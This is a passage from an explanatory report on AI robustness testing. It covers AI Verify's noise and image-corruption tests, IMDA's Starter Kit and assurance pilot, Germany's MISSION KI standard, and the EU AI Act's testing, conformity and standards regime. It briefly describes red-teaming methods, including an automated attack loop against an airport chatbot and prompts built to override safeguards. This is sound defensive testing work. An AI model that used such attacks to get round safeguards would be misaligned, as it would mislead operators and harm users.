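| Explainability | How much each input contributes to the predictions | None |
| Safety | None | Benchmarks and red-teaming for harmful or false output |
| Robustness | Accuracy with and without added noise | The same benchmark with altered prompts |
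| Fairness | Error rates compared across groups | Benchmarks and red-teaming for harm to people or groups |

The other seven principles rely on process checks, although some also require running the system. Under reproducibility, the organisation repeats the same input several times and checks whether the outputs stay within limits the system's owner accepts. This is a reliability test with an acceptance criterion, even though the framework classifies it as documentation. A buyer of a third-party model also has to use its own test set to check the vendor's accuracy claim, which would be useful for the hospital with the triage program.

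AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* lists 106 checks for a generative system, ten of them under robustness. One of the ten is the technical test, and the rest cover matters such as data quality, suspicious users and monitoring after release. Some checks require less than their stated outcome suggests. For example, one outcome is to consider whether the system's own operation could invalidate the data it learned from, as when nurses start to copy the triage program. The only step listed is to document the system's intended uses, risks and limitations, which an organisation could do without considering the question.

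### The Robustness Toolbox

The original software tests one model at a time. According to AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works*, the user uploads the model as a file and the software examines only its outputs, so the test needs black-box access. The user also supplies test data with the correct answers. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023), the software supports models that learn from labelled examples to choose a category or predict a number, but not language models.

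AI Verify Foundation's *Robustness Toolbox* describes the main robustness test, which uses a *boundary attack*. Suppose the model correctly recognises a picture of a stop sign. The software first adds heavy salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, until the model gets the sign wrong. It then removes as much of the noise as it can while the model still gets it wrong. The final picture lies close to the boundary between two categories, where a slightly smaller change would restore the right answer. The software does this for the whole test set and reports the model's accuracy on the original and altered data, along with how many samples it altered and how many it failed to alter.

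These figures are hard to interpret. The search succeeds only when the model gets the altered picture wrong, so accuracy on the altered data seems to depend mainly on how often the search fails. The amount of noise needed to fool the model would be more useful, but the documented output doesn't include it. One classifier might be fooled by a few specks and another only by noise that covers a third of the picture, yet both could receive the same score. To compare them, a tester would have to measure the difference between each original and its altered copy.

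The test is also poorly matched to the data. The developers designed the boundary attack for images and advise caution with tables of data, on which it is "not well-tested". But AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*, an overview of the toolkit, lists it as the robustness method for tables and a different test for images. AI Verify's *aiverify-robustness-toolbox*, the current software package, includes examples of both. Salt-and-pepper noise resembles the output of a faulty camera sensor, but it has no obvious counterpart in a loan application or a patient's record. The triage hospital needs to know what happens when the blood-pressure reading is missing, which this test wouldn't show.

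### The Image Corruption Toolbox

The image test is much closer to the corruption test in the previous section. AI Verify Foundation's *Image Corruption Toolbox* describes 19 kinds of corruption in four groups:

- general noise, in three forms;
- blur, in six forms, including a badly focused lens and horizontal or vertical motion;
- digital changes, such as brightness, contrast, compression and tilt;
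- rain, fog and snow.

The software applies each corruption at five levels of severity and reports the accuracy at every level, which gives 95 results besides the accuracy on the original pictures. If the report includes all four groups of corruptions, a developer can't hide a weakness in fog by testing only with noise. The line charts show whether accuracy declines gradually or drops suddenly at some point.

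The documentation doesn't list severity levels among the inputs, so different companies will normally use the same levels. This makes their results easier to compare, at least on the same pictures. However, as with the stop-sign detector in the AMLAS example, someone still has to check whether level 3 fog resembles the fog on a particular road.

In both toolboxes, the user chooses the test data. The software doesn't collect the training data, so it can't check whether the model was trained on the test pictures. It also can't check whether those pictures are a random sample of what the system will process in use. A company that uploads 500 sharp pictures taken at noon will learn little about how the system performs on winter evenings.

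### A sample report with a 24-point drop

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023) shows how process checks and technical tests fit together, using a mock model that predicts whether a loan applicant will default. The report's imaginary company answered "yes" to 32 of 85 process checks, "no" to 29 and "not applicable" to 24. The summary page lists all three technical tests as "successfully run", which means that the software finished them, though a reader could take it to mean that the model passed.

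The robustness page shows the model's accuracy falling from 50% on the original data to 26% on the altered data. The report calls the drop large, says the model "may not be robust", and suggests adding noise to the training data. The advice is sensible, but the report doesn't explain how big a drop must be to count as large.

The comparison also ignores how accurate the model was to begin with. The robustness page comments only on the decline in accuracy, and explains that a robust model has similar accuracy on both datasets. By that standard, random guessing between two outcomes would count as robust, because it would get about 50% of the answers right on each dataset. The road-sign example in the first section showed the same problem.

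The process checks appear on the previous page. The company has completed three of the seven on robustness, not implemented two and marked two as not applicable. No rule connects these answers to the test result, so the report is most useful when someone reads both pages together. For instance, a large drop is more worrying if the company also has no plan to monitor the system.

### Project Moonshot and the Starter Kit

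Language models needed other tools because most of their answers are free text. On 31 May 2024, IMDA released a beta version of Project Moonshot, an open-source toolkit for testing these models. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Singapore launches generative AI testing toolkit Project Moonshot* (2024) describes it as one of the first open-source tools to combine benchmarks with red-teaming. In AI Verify, the robustness test for generative systems repeats a benchmark after adding typing errors, synonyms or different punctuation to the prompts. For example, a shop could compare its chatbot's answers to "What is your refund policy?" and "Wat is you're refund polcy".

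IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) explains how to plan such tests. It applies to finished applications, such as a company's chatbot, as well as the language models inside them. The draft covered four risks: false answers, undesirable content, leaks of sensitive data, and prompts designed to override the safeguards. After consulting more than 60 companies, IMDA added biased decisions as a fifth and published version 1.0 in January. Testers are supposed to check robustness as part of testing for each of the five risks, by varying the wording and adding errors, rather than treat it as a separate risk.

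The tester starts with the whole application and then examines its parts, such as the filters or the component that looks up documents. Testing the parts can reveal faults that don't show up in the application's answers. If a chatbot finds the wrong document but still gives the correct refund period, it will pass a test of its answers and may give the wrong period when the shop changes its policy.

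IMDA also recommends running an evaluation several times and looking at the average, lowest and highest scores. These scores help show whether the evaluation is stable, but system B from the first section would score close to 90% in every large run while getting different answers wrong each time. A tester therefore has to compare the runs prompt by prompt.

IMDA suggests testing with at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more unusual cases if the risk is high. By the formula in the previous section, a system that handles 200 random prompts without a failure could still fail on up to about 1.5% of prompts. Tests of this size are enough to catch a common fault before release, but they can't show that serious mistakes are rare.

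IMDA underestimates how many prompts are needed to detect rare failures. It states in a footnote that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts. That many prompts would reveal at least one such failure only about 63% of the time, and 99.99% confidence would take about 92,000. The higher figure strengthens IMDA's argument that testing with huge numbers of prompts may be impractical and that red-teaming should supplement benchmarks. But a company that relied on the footnote would be far too confident in a test that found no failures.

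### Pairing 17 applications with 16 testing firms

Much of this advice draws on the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched in February 2025 to develop good practice by testing applications that companies were already using. According to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, 17 organisations supplied applications, and each worked with one or two of 16 specialist testing firms. Some chose their own partner, and the foundation matched others. About half of the 33 organisations were based in Singapore. Almost all the applications were already in service, mostly with a person checking the output.

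The testing took place between March and May 2025, and the foundation published 17 case studies on 29 May. In one of them, which IMDA summarises in the Starter Kit, the firm Prism Eval tested a chatbot that answers travellers' questions at Singapore's Changi Airport. The firm and the airport chose six kinds of unwanted behaviour, including misinformation, hate and help with illegal activities. Software then wrote prompts to provoke this behaviour, a language model judged the chatbot's replies, and the software used these judgements to improve its next prompts. This method can find weaknesses that a fixed list of tests would miss. IMDA's summary describes the method but doesn't include how often the attacks worked, so it isn't evidence that the chatbot was robust.

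Judging free text was one of the main difficulties. IMDA warns that AI judges can be inconsistent and may prefer longer answers, and advises having experts check a sample of their verdicts. Good test data were also hard to obtain because companies' records may be incomplete, inconsistent or badly organised. Testers can generate artificial examples from a few real ones, but the artificial ones may lack the oddities of real customers. Public benchmarks seldom match a company's own products, laws or language. EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reports that the organisers found human experts essential at every stage, from designing tests to interpreting the results.

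The pilot showed that outside firms could test working applications within about three months. It could not show how reliable such applications usually are, because it was too small and varied and the companies had chosen to take part. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, the organisers planned to continue the collaboration in another form, such as an assurance clinic, and had already recruited the first members of the next group.

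### Guidance on agents

The Starter Kit covers applications that produce text, and IMDA leaves agents to future versions. This is a considerable gap because an agent can write a polite, accurate message and still refund the wrong customer. The kit mentions that an output filter can check whether an agent's tool calls are safe and valid before the agent carries them out, but it has no full procedure for testing this.

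Singapore's other guidance on agents includes IMDA's Model Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in 2026, which describes the risks of agents and good practice for managing them. Under the framework, people remain accountable for what agents do. AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* notes that a May 2026 update added case studies of organisations applying the recommendations. A separate government framework from 2025 lists risks by agent capability and pairs them with technical controls. These documents help an online shop decide, for example, that refunds above €50 need a person's approval. The shop still has to design its own test, such as the one in the previous section, to find out whether the agent can get around that rule.

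### Germany's MISSION KI standard

MISSION KI, a German government initiative led by the national academy of engineering, acatech, takes a similar approach. acatech's *Mission KI* (2023) announced a group of organisations that would develop quality standards as the basis for a voluntary seal. The group presented a standard and an online testing portal in Berlin on 26 November 2025. According to *Verifiable AI quality* (2025), a press release from VDE, a German engineering association that took part, the standard is for systems below the EU's high-risk threshold. It would suit the Norwegian shopping recommender better than the triage program.

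Like ALTAI, the standard builds on the EU expert group's ethics guidelines, according to OECD's *MISSION KI*. It groups principles such as transparency, non-discrimination and reliability into six quality dimensions. VDE (2025) says the developers translated these dimensions into clear criteria and checkable measures. The aim is to turn values that everyone supports into something an assessor can observe. The table applies this idea to the recommender, with invented details.

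| Level | Shopping recommender |
|---|---|
| Value | Reliability |
| Criterion | The recommender copes with badly written listings |
| Indicator | How much its suggestions change when a listing contains typing errors |
| Observable | The share of 1,000 listings for which at least eight of ten suggestions stay the same |

Two assessors could measure the share in the last row and agree on it, unlike the ALTAI scores for the real recommender, which differed widely. To turn it into a rating, they also need to know what share counts as good and how to combine it with other observations. An average would let excellent documentation compensate for a poor test result. Letting the lowest result determine the rating would prevent this, but one minor weakness could then spoil an otherwise good assessment. A buyer should therefore ask for the individual results behind any rating.

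The project has also set up centres where developers can get help, including one at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) that specialises in health. DFKI's *TrustifAI* describes the planned standard as a voluntary minimum. A minimum for many kinds of product will probably be less demanding than a test written for one kind.

### Thresholds left to the owner

The main objection to ALTAI was that a team can give satisfactory answers without measuring anything. AI Verify partly meets this objection because an outsider with the same model and data can repeat its tests and challenge the results. A drop from 50% to 26% is also much harder to explain away than a vague answer. The table compares AI Verify's two robustness tools and the Starter Kit against the five parts of a test specification.

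| Part of the specification | Robustness Toolbox | Image Corruption Toolbox | Starter Kit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object tested | The model | The model | The whole application, then its parts |
| Expected behaviour | The correct answer in the user's data | The correct answer in the user's data | Expected answers or criteria that the tester writes |
| Disturbance applied | Noise found by a search | 19 corruptions at five levels | Rewording, errors and attacks that the tester chooses |
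| Procedure | Automatic, on the user's data | Automatic, on the user's data | Advice on prompts, repeated runs and judges |
| Acceptance criterion | None | None | The organisation sets one before testing |

The developers have reasons for the two empty cells. The 2023 primer explains that AI Verify has no pass or fail because it doesn't define ethical standards. IMDA adds in the Starter Kit that no single baseline could suit every application. An invented fact, for example, does little harm in a poem but could be dangerous in medical advice. The Fraunhofer catalogue is based on the same reasoning.

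These are good reasons not to impose the same threshold on everyone, but they don't explain why a company can complete the robustness test without choosing its own. According to the same primer, the toolkit verifies the claimed performance of AI systems, and such a claim would serve as the threshold. If the maker of the road-sign classifier claims at least 90% accuracy in level 3 fog, the software could print that figure beside the result. Under safety, the framework requires organisations testing generative AI to identify who will decide whether the scores are acceptable, but the robustness test has no such step.

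In its newer guidance, IMDA also tells organisations to set thresholds before they test, partly to prevent them from changing the standard to suit the results. It accepts no benchmark failures for content such as illegal material on terrorism. For less serious risks, an organisation can compare the application with a person doing the same job, a competing product, the underlying model or an earlier version. The organisation may change the threshold after testing if it can justify doing so, for example because another safeguard will catch the errors.

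Some of these comparisons are stricter than others. The human standard is often the most relevant, as it was for Copenhagen's dispatchers. IMDA also allows a company with no other reference point to base its threshold on a quick trial of the application itself. This would tend to give a weak application a low threshold, so the company should at least ask someone who knows the consequences of a mistake whether that level is acceptable.

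Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, shows that a default pass mark can work alongside local judgement. It has 1,600 prompts, and the default is safe responses to 95% of them, but agencies can change this figure. The default seems lenient, because an application could give 80 unsafe responses and still pass. The developers argue that most users are harmless and that no application can resist every clever attack. They also require an investigation of even a single failure if it could seriously mislead citizens. An agency that prefers 90% has to change the setting, so a reviewer can ask why.

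## What the EU AI Act and its standards require of robustness testing

The EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to set thresholds before they test, whereas a company can run AI Verify's robustness test without setting one because that framework is voluntary. A provider is an organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and then sells it or uses it under its own name. The Act gives no figures for accuracy or robustness, and the first of these duties will apply from 2 December 2027.

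### From ethics guidelines to binding duties

The expert group's 2019 guidelines and ALTAI were voluntary too, but the Commission soon moved towards regulation. It published a white paper in February 2020 and a draft law in April 2021, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, an account of the Act's origins. The Parliament and the member states reached a compromise in December 2023 and adopted the law in June 2024. The Act's introductory paragraphs cite the group's seven requirements as desirable principles for AI in general. The Act makes some of these principles binding requirements for high-risk systems, according to the legal analysis *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

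A system can be high-risk for two reasons. The first is that its use is listed in Annex III, which includes biometric identification, hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. The second is that it is part of a product, such as a medical device or a lift, that an outside body must check under one of the safety laws in Annex I. The hospital's triage program is therefore high-risk, while the Norwegian shopping recommender is not.

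The lawmakers also rearranged Requirement 2. Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, while general safety comes mainly under Article 9, on risk management. The expert group had asked for a fall-back plan, but under the Act this is only one possible way to achieve robustness. Neither article mentions reproducibility.

### Article 15 paragraph by paragraph

Article 15(1) of the AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's life (European Commission, *Article 15*; text unchanged since 2024). A triage program that passes its tests at launch but deteriorates over the next two years could therefore breach this requirement.

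Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to work with measurement institutes and other experts to encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. The paragraph sets no deadline.

Under paragraph 3, the provider's instructions for use must declare the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The paragraph doesn't mention robustness, but Article 13, on transparency, requires the instructions to state the level of robustness that the provider tested and any known circumstances that could reduce it. If the supplier of the triage program knows that missing readings cause errors, it has to tell the hospital.

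The Act's main rule on robustness, Article 15(4), requires high-risk AI systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, especially those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Examples include a slipping blood-pressure cuff and a nurse's typing error. Read literally, this is a much stricter standard than the "appropriate" level of robustness required by Article 15(1), because a supplier could nearly always collect more data or add another sensor. The two requirements are consistent only if "possible" takes account of cost and purpose, but Article 15(4) includes no such qualification.

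The same paragraph mentions backups as a way to achieve robustness, so the hospital's paper protocol would count in the program's favour. It also requires providers of systems that keep learning in use to limit feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its future inputs, as when nurses copy the triage program's outputs.

Paragraph 5 requires providers, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to the three kinds of attack listed in ALTAI and to the poisoning of ready-made components that a developer builds into a model. A mistyped temperature therefore falls under paragraph 4, while a deliberately falsified one falls under paragraph 5, even if both cause the same error in the program.

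The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. Under one of the changes, a product that also falls under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and meets the conditions in that law automatically satisfies the cybersecurity part of Article 15. Its provider still has to show that it is accurate and robust.

### Thresholds set before the test

Article 15 describes the result a system must achieve, and Article 9 covers how the provider must test for it. The European Commission's *Article 9* requires a provider to identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and judge the remaining risk acceptable. The provider must also test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose.

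This is effectively an acceptance criterion, and it rules out choosing a threshold after seeing the result. But the Act doesn't define "probabilistic threshold", and the definition can decide whether a system passes. In the triage program's test with missing readings, the hospital required at least 99% of the sickest patients to stay in category 1, and 993 of 1,000 did. If the threshold applies to the observed rate, the program passed. If the provider has to show with 95% confidence that the true error rate is below 1%, the program failed, because seven errors in 1,000 are compatible with a true rate of about 1.3%. To pass under this interpretation, it could have made at most four errors. Both interpretations are plausible, and the second protects patients better.

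Providers also have to choose which disturbances to test themselves, using their risk analysis. This analysis must cover foreseeable misuse as well as the intended use, and providers have to consider whether the system could harm children or other vulnerable groups. For example, a triage program trained mostly on adults might mistake a baby's normal pulse for an emergency.

| Part of the specification | What the Act requires | What the provider decides |
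|---|---|---|
| Object tested | The high-risk system, with its version | Which components to test separately |
| Expected behaviour | Consistent performance for the intended purpose | What counts as an error |
| Disturbance applied | Errors, faults, inconsistencies and attacks | Which ones, and how severe |
| Procedure | Tests before release, with logs and signed reports | The data, the number of tests and the method |
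| Acceptance criterion | Metrics and thresholds set in advance | The metrics and their values |

### Who decides what is appropriate

The provider makes the first decision in every row of this table, but others can influence or overrule that decision. The Commission must issue guidelines on Articles 8 to 15, and it can adopt technical rules, known as common specifications, if suitable standards are missing. After a system goes on sale, national supervisors can challenge the provider's choices, and courts can review the supervisors' decisions.

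Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published guides for providers. Its robustness guide has an annex of metrics and tests and a self-assessment questionnaire. The guides are not binding, and in its accuracy guide AESIA presents its advice as a stopgap until European standards are ready.

### Internal control and notified bodies

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under one route, *internal control*, the provider verifies its own quality management, examines its own technical file, and checks its development process. The capAI procedure was an early attempt to organise this work. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the rules for this route. Under the other, the provider applies to a *notified body*, an independent organisation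 that a member state has authorised to assess products.

The European Commission's *Article 43* and the 2026 amendments determine which route applies:

- For most uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, providers always use internal control.
- For biometric systems, providers may choose internal control only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body.
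- For products under Annex I, providers follow the procedure in the product's own safety law, which often involves a notified body.

Harmonised standards are European standards that the Commission has officially recognised as a way to comply with a law. None yet covers robustness, so the maker of a face-recognition system would need a notified body. The maker of a hiring program has no robustness standard to follow either, but would not need a notified body. For most Annex III uses, the lack of a standard does not change whether a notified body is required, although an outside assessor would arguably be more useful where no standard exists. The Commission can later extend the notified-body route to these uses, after considering how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

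### The triage program on each route

The triage program could take either route. Annex III lists its use, which would mean internal control. But software that influences how urgently doctors treat a patient is probably also a medical device, and medical-device law may require a notified body. When both apply, the 2026 amendments require the device procedure. The Copenhagen panel couldn't establish whether the cardiac-arrest program was a medical device. Under the Act, that classification could determine whether an outsider sees the test results before release.

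Both routes require the supplier to compile a technical file. The European Commission's *Annex IV* requires the file to include the testing procedures, the main characteristics of the test data, the metrics for accuracy and robustness, and all test reports, dated and signed. For the missing-reading test, the supplier would describe version 2.3 of the program, the 1,000 altered records, and the share of patients who stayed in category 1. The supplier must also explain why its metrics are suitable. Annex IV does not explicitly require the same explanation for thresholds, though they should appear in the file's description of risk management.

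The routes treat this file differently. The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the notified body's powers, most of which also apply to medical devices.

| Question | Internal control | Notified body |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges the robustness tests before release? | The supplier | The notified body |
| Who can examine the data? | The supplier | The notified body too, where its task requires this |
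| What happens if a test is unconvincing? | The supplier decides whether to do another | The body can demand more tests, and must run its own if it remains dissatisfied |
| Who can examine the trained model? | The supplier | The body too, but only as a last resort |
| What happens after release? | The supplier monitors the program | The supplier monitors it, and the body carries out regular audits and may test again |

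A reviewer at the notified body could raise the nurse's earlier objection that every test record came from a patient whose cuff had worked, and could demand a better test. Under internal control, the objection would matter only if someone at the supplier, or later a supervisor, thought of it.

A notified body has more power than a Z-Inspection panel because it can refuse a certificate. It also has better access than many auditors, although it may see the model itself only after everything else. However, the supplier chooses and pays the body, which gives it some commercial reason not to be the strictest in the market.

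On both routes, a system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. A system that keeps learning doesn't need one for planned changes that the provider described in the original file. The file must also include the tests for those changes.

### The European standards

A joint committee of the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing the harmonised standards for the Act. The Commission's Joint Research Centre considers that technical standards help define how providers can meet the Act's requirements in practice. Once CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and can then list it in the EU's Official Journal, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A provider that follows a listed standard has a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that authorities assume it meets the requirements the standard covers. A provider may also comply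 in another way, but must then explain its solution in detail.

| Standard | Subject | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286:2026 | Quality management | Published in August and listed in the Official Journal in October |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Draft; comments closed in January |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft; sent out for comment in May |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In preparation |

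Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports that the Commission announced the listing of the quality-management standard, the first harmonised standard for the Act, on 19 October. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes it as a guide to setting up and improving a provider's management system. The draft in ELOT's *prEN 18286* defines "quality" as compliance with all the duties the Act places on providers. A company can therefore use the standard to organise its testing, but the standard doesn't specify how many errors a triage program, for example, may make.

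The draft on accuracy and robustness is the most important one for testers. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *prSRPS EN 18229-2* (2025), an identical national version, describes its requirements as high-level and horizontal, meaning they apply across all sectors and organisations adapt them to their own field. Such a standard can require a provider to choose and justify a threshold, as the ISO/IEC draft on neural networks does, but it can hardly set the same limit for hiring programs and patient triage.

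CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) is also relevant to setting thresholds, because the acceptable level of risk should determine how many errors a system may make. VDE expects the planned standard on conformity assessment to list the types of evidence needed for each requirement, which would help notified bodies reach consistent decisions.

Work on the standards is late. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that they could publish a draft without a final vote if it passed the previous stage, in which national members comment and vote. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as an exceptional, temporary measure. The two bodies would deal with any remaining comments in the next version, so if an expert spots a weak robustness requirement during the comment stage, providers may still have to work with it until the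 revision.

On 27 November, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, also asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request matters for robustness because the committee's wording will affect which tests providers consider sufficient.

### The timetable after the 2026 amendments

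The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for Annex I products. In November 2025 the Commission proposed tying the start dates to the availability of standards instead. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* explains that the duties would have begun six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, with a final deadline for each group. Parliament and the member states dropped that link and made the final deadlines the fixed start dates. ICTRecht's *The Digital Omnibus for AI is here* (2026) identifies the amendments as Regulation 2026/1744, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that they took effect on 27 July 2026.

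| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I products |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

So as of December 2026, no provider has to comply with Article 9 or 15 yet. The duties have fixed start dates, which makes planning easier, but they will start even if the robustness standard isn't ready. The triage program belongs to both groups. The amendments settle which procedure it must follow, but not which date applies to it, so a cautious supplier would prepare for December 2027.

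Systems already on the market are exempt unless their design changes significantly or they are intended for public authorities. The exemption covers a whole type and model, so a supplier that sells one copy of a hiring program before December 2027 can go on selling identical copies afterwards without meeting the new requirements. This spares companies the cost of reassessing old products, but it rewards them for leaving a system unchanged, even though distribution shift may make it less reliable every year.

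Some products could also face fewer robustness duties. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where product-safety laws already offer at least the same protection as Articles 9 to 15, so that providers don't have to meet the same requirement twice. The amendments forbid lowering the overall level of protection. For machinery, the requirements will come through the EU's machinery law instead.

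### Fines

The Act makes providers responsible for meeting Article 15, and a breach can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Owotogbe and colleagues note. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €60 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, and the 2026 amendments extended this rule to somewhat larger firms, known as small mid-caps. A company covered by this rule with a turnover of €100 million would therefore pay at most €3 million.

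These sums are large enough to make most companies take testing seriously. But to fine a supplier, a supervisor must first show that the program's level of robustness was inappropriate. That is easy if the supplier never tested the program with missing readings, and much harder if the supplier set a limit of 2% and gave reasons for it.

### The dispute over vague terms

Critics say the Act's terms are too vague to guide a tester. Owotogbe and colleagues write that the Act sets important expectations but doesn't by itself provide an operational specification for robustness audits. Nessler and colleagues, who commented on the 2023 draft, wanted the law itself to require providers to derive their performance limits from the risk analysis.

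The final Act only partly answers the criticisms by Nessler and colleagues. Article 9 requires both an acceptable remaining risk and thresholds set in advance, but it doesn't explicitly require providers to derive one from the other. A provider could choose a threshold it knows its system will meet, and argue separately that the risk is acceptable. The Act also keeps the phrase "sufficiently representative", which they had criticised, without saying how to select the test data.

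Defenders of the Act's wording argue, as the developers of AI Verify and the Fraunhofer catalogue do, that the right threshold depends on a system's intended purpose, since the same articles apply to hiring programs, face recognition and patient triage. Technical methods also change faster than legislation, and committees can revise a standard more easily than Parliament can amend a law. Legal scholars have accepted part of this division of labour between legislation and standards. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* is meant to inform the harmonised standards and the benchmarks under Article 15.

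The reply is a good explanation of why the Act contains no figures, but a less convincing one of who will supply them. The draft robustness standard also has to cover every sector, so it is likely to leave the decision to the provider. Under internal control, the provider then assesses its own choice. The choice also isn't purely technical, because it involves balancing missed emergencies against false alarms on patients' behalf, and neither software engineers nor standards committees have any special authority to do that.

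The instructions for use must state the tested level of robustness, so the hospital can see the result even though the Act doesn't entitle it to see the supplier's technical file. The hospital's doctors can compare that level with what they would accept, and ask which readings were missing in the test.

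## How far the tests are left underspecified, and the proposed remedies

The EU AI Act lets providers choose their own disturbances and limits, and the voluntary frameworks often leave even more open. When critics call such frameworks vague, they may be making any of five complaints. A framework may name no test, or set no acceptance criterion. Its assessors may lack access to the system, or the time and skill to test it. Two panels might also reach different verdicts on the same system. These complaints need different remedies, since naming a test doesn't help assessors who can't run the model.

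### Which complaints apply to which frameworks

| Complaint | Applies most to | Applies least to |
|---|---|---|
| No named test | ALTAI, Z-Inspection, capAI | AI Verify's toolboxes, which run a set attack or 19 corruptions |
| No acceptance criterion | ALTAI, Z-Inspection, AI Verify's toolboxes | AMLAS, the Fraunhofer catalogue and the AI Act, which make the developer set one |
| Too little access | Z-Inspection, and ALTAI when an organisation bought its system | AMLAS, which developers apply to their own models, and notified bodies under the AI Act |
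| Too little time or skill | Z-Inspection, whose experts are volunteers, and AMLAS, which demands a great deal of data | AI Verify's toolboxes, which automate the test runs |
| Different verdicts | ALTAI, Z-Inspection | AI Verify's toolboxes, if both assessors use the same model and data |

AMLAS, the Fraunhofer catalogue and the AI Act don't name a particular test either, but they still require limits and evidence. This approach may be better than prescribing a test, which can be wrong for the system, as when AI Verify uses an image attack on tables of data. The lack of a named test matters most in ALTAI and Z-Inspection, which assessors can complete without running any test.

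Assessors' access and skill depend more on the particular assessment than on the framework. The Brescia panel had both but still left the testing to others. A rule requiring a test result for every robustness issue might have changed that.

You can tell whether a framework names a test by reading it, but finding out whether two panels would agree requires comparing their verdicts, which few researchers have done.

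### How often assessors agree

The most direct evidence comes from the Norwegian recommender study, whose four ALTAI assessments differed widely. None of the Z-Inspection cases described earlier had a second panel, but working groups within a panel often filed similar issues under different requirements.

In a neighbouring field, *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) reports on two assessors who scored the strength of security controls from 0 to 3. They used frozen snapshots so that the evidence couldn't change between assessments. Of the 30 pairs of scores, 18 (60%) were identical, 11 were one level apart, and one was further apart.

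Some of this agreement would have occurred by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters most when one answer is much more common than the others. When Owotogbe and colleagues selected studies for their review of robustness auditing, two researchers independently read 606 texts and agreed on 94% of them. But they rejected most of the texts, and two people who both reject nearly everything will often agree by chance. Their kappa was 0.74, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 78% agreement.

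For ordered scales such as 0 to 3, a weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. The security assessors had a kappa of 0.58 when a one-level difference counted as a third of the largest possible disagreement, and 0.73 when it counted as a ninth. The higher figure is appropriate if a near miss does little harm, but a buyer who insists on level 2 needs to know whether the score is 1 or 2. With only 30 pairs, the true rate of exact agreement could plausibly be anywhere between 42% and 75%, even if the pairs were independent.

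The assessors disagreed mainly when a document described a control, such as a scan for software vulnerabilities, but nothing else in the snapshot showed that anyone enforced it. One assessor could credit the description while the other wanted proof. Under the framework's rule for such cases, assessors should not treat weak evidence as a sign that the control exists. ALTAI and Z-Inspection rely heavily on descriptions, so their assessors probably face this problem often. A dated test log would leave less room for interpretation, though the security study didn't measure how much this would help.

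Consistency matters even more if certificates are meant to guide buyers. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) proposes independent certification so that governments and companies can rank systems by trustworthiness, and calls for periodic reviews of whether certifiers agree with one another. Such a ranking would need these reviews, because if one certifier gives a product level 2 and another gives its competitor level 3, the difference may come from the certifiers rather than the products.

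Auditors who don't share a method can hardly be consistent. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits that examine AI as part of a larger system, identifies more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. Over half of the documents it reviews don't specify who the auditor should be, and more than 66% of the audits are concepts or proposals. In American aviation, by contrast, third-party auditors must complete training in a specific quality standard.

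Companies that build the most advanced models also lack universally accepted audit criteria with enough detail, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which warns that inconsistent methods could produce unreliable results. It recommends a common sequence of steps for every audit, including a check that the tested system is the one in use. This would make audits easier to compare, but two auditors could follow the same steps and still choose different limits.

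### MANOLO's search for technical tools

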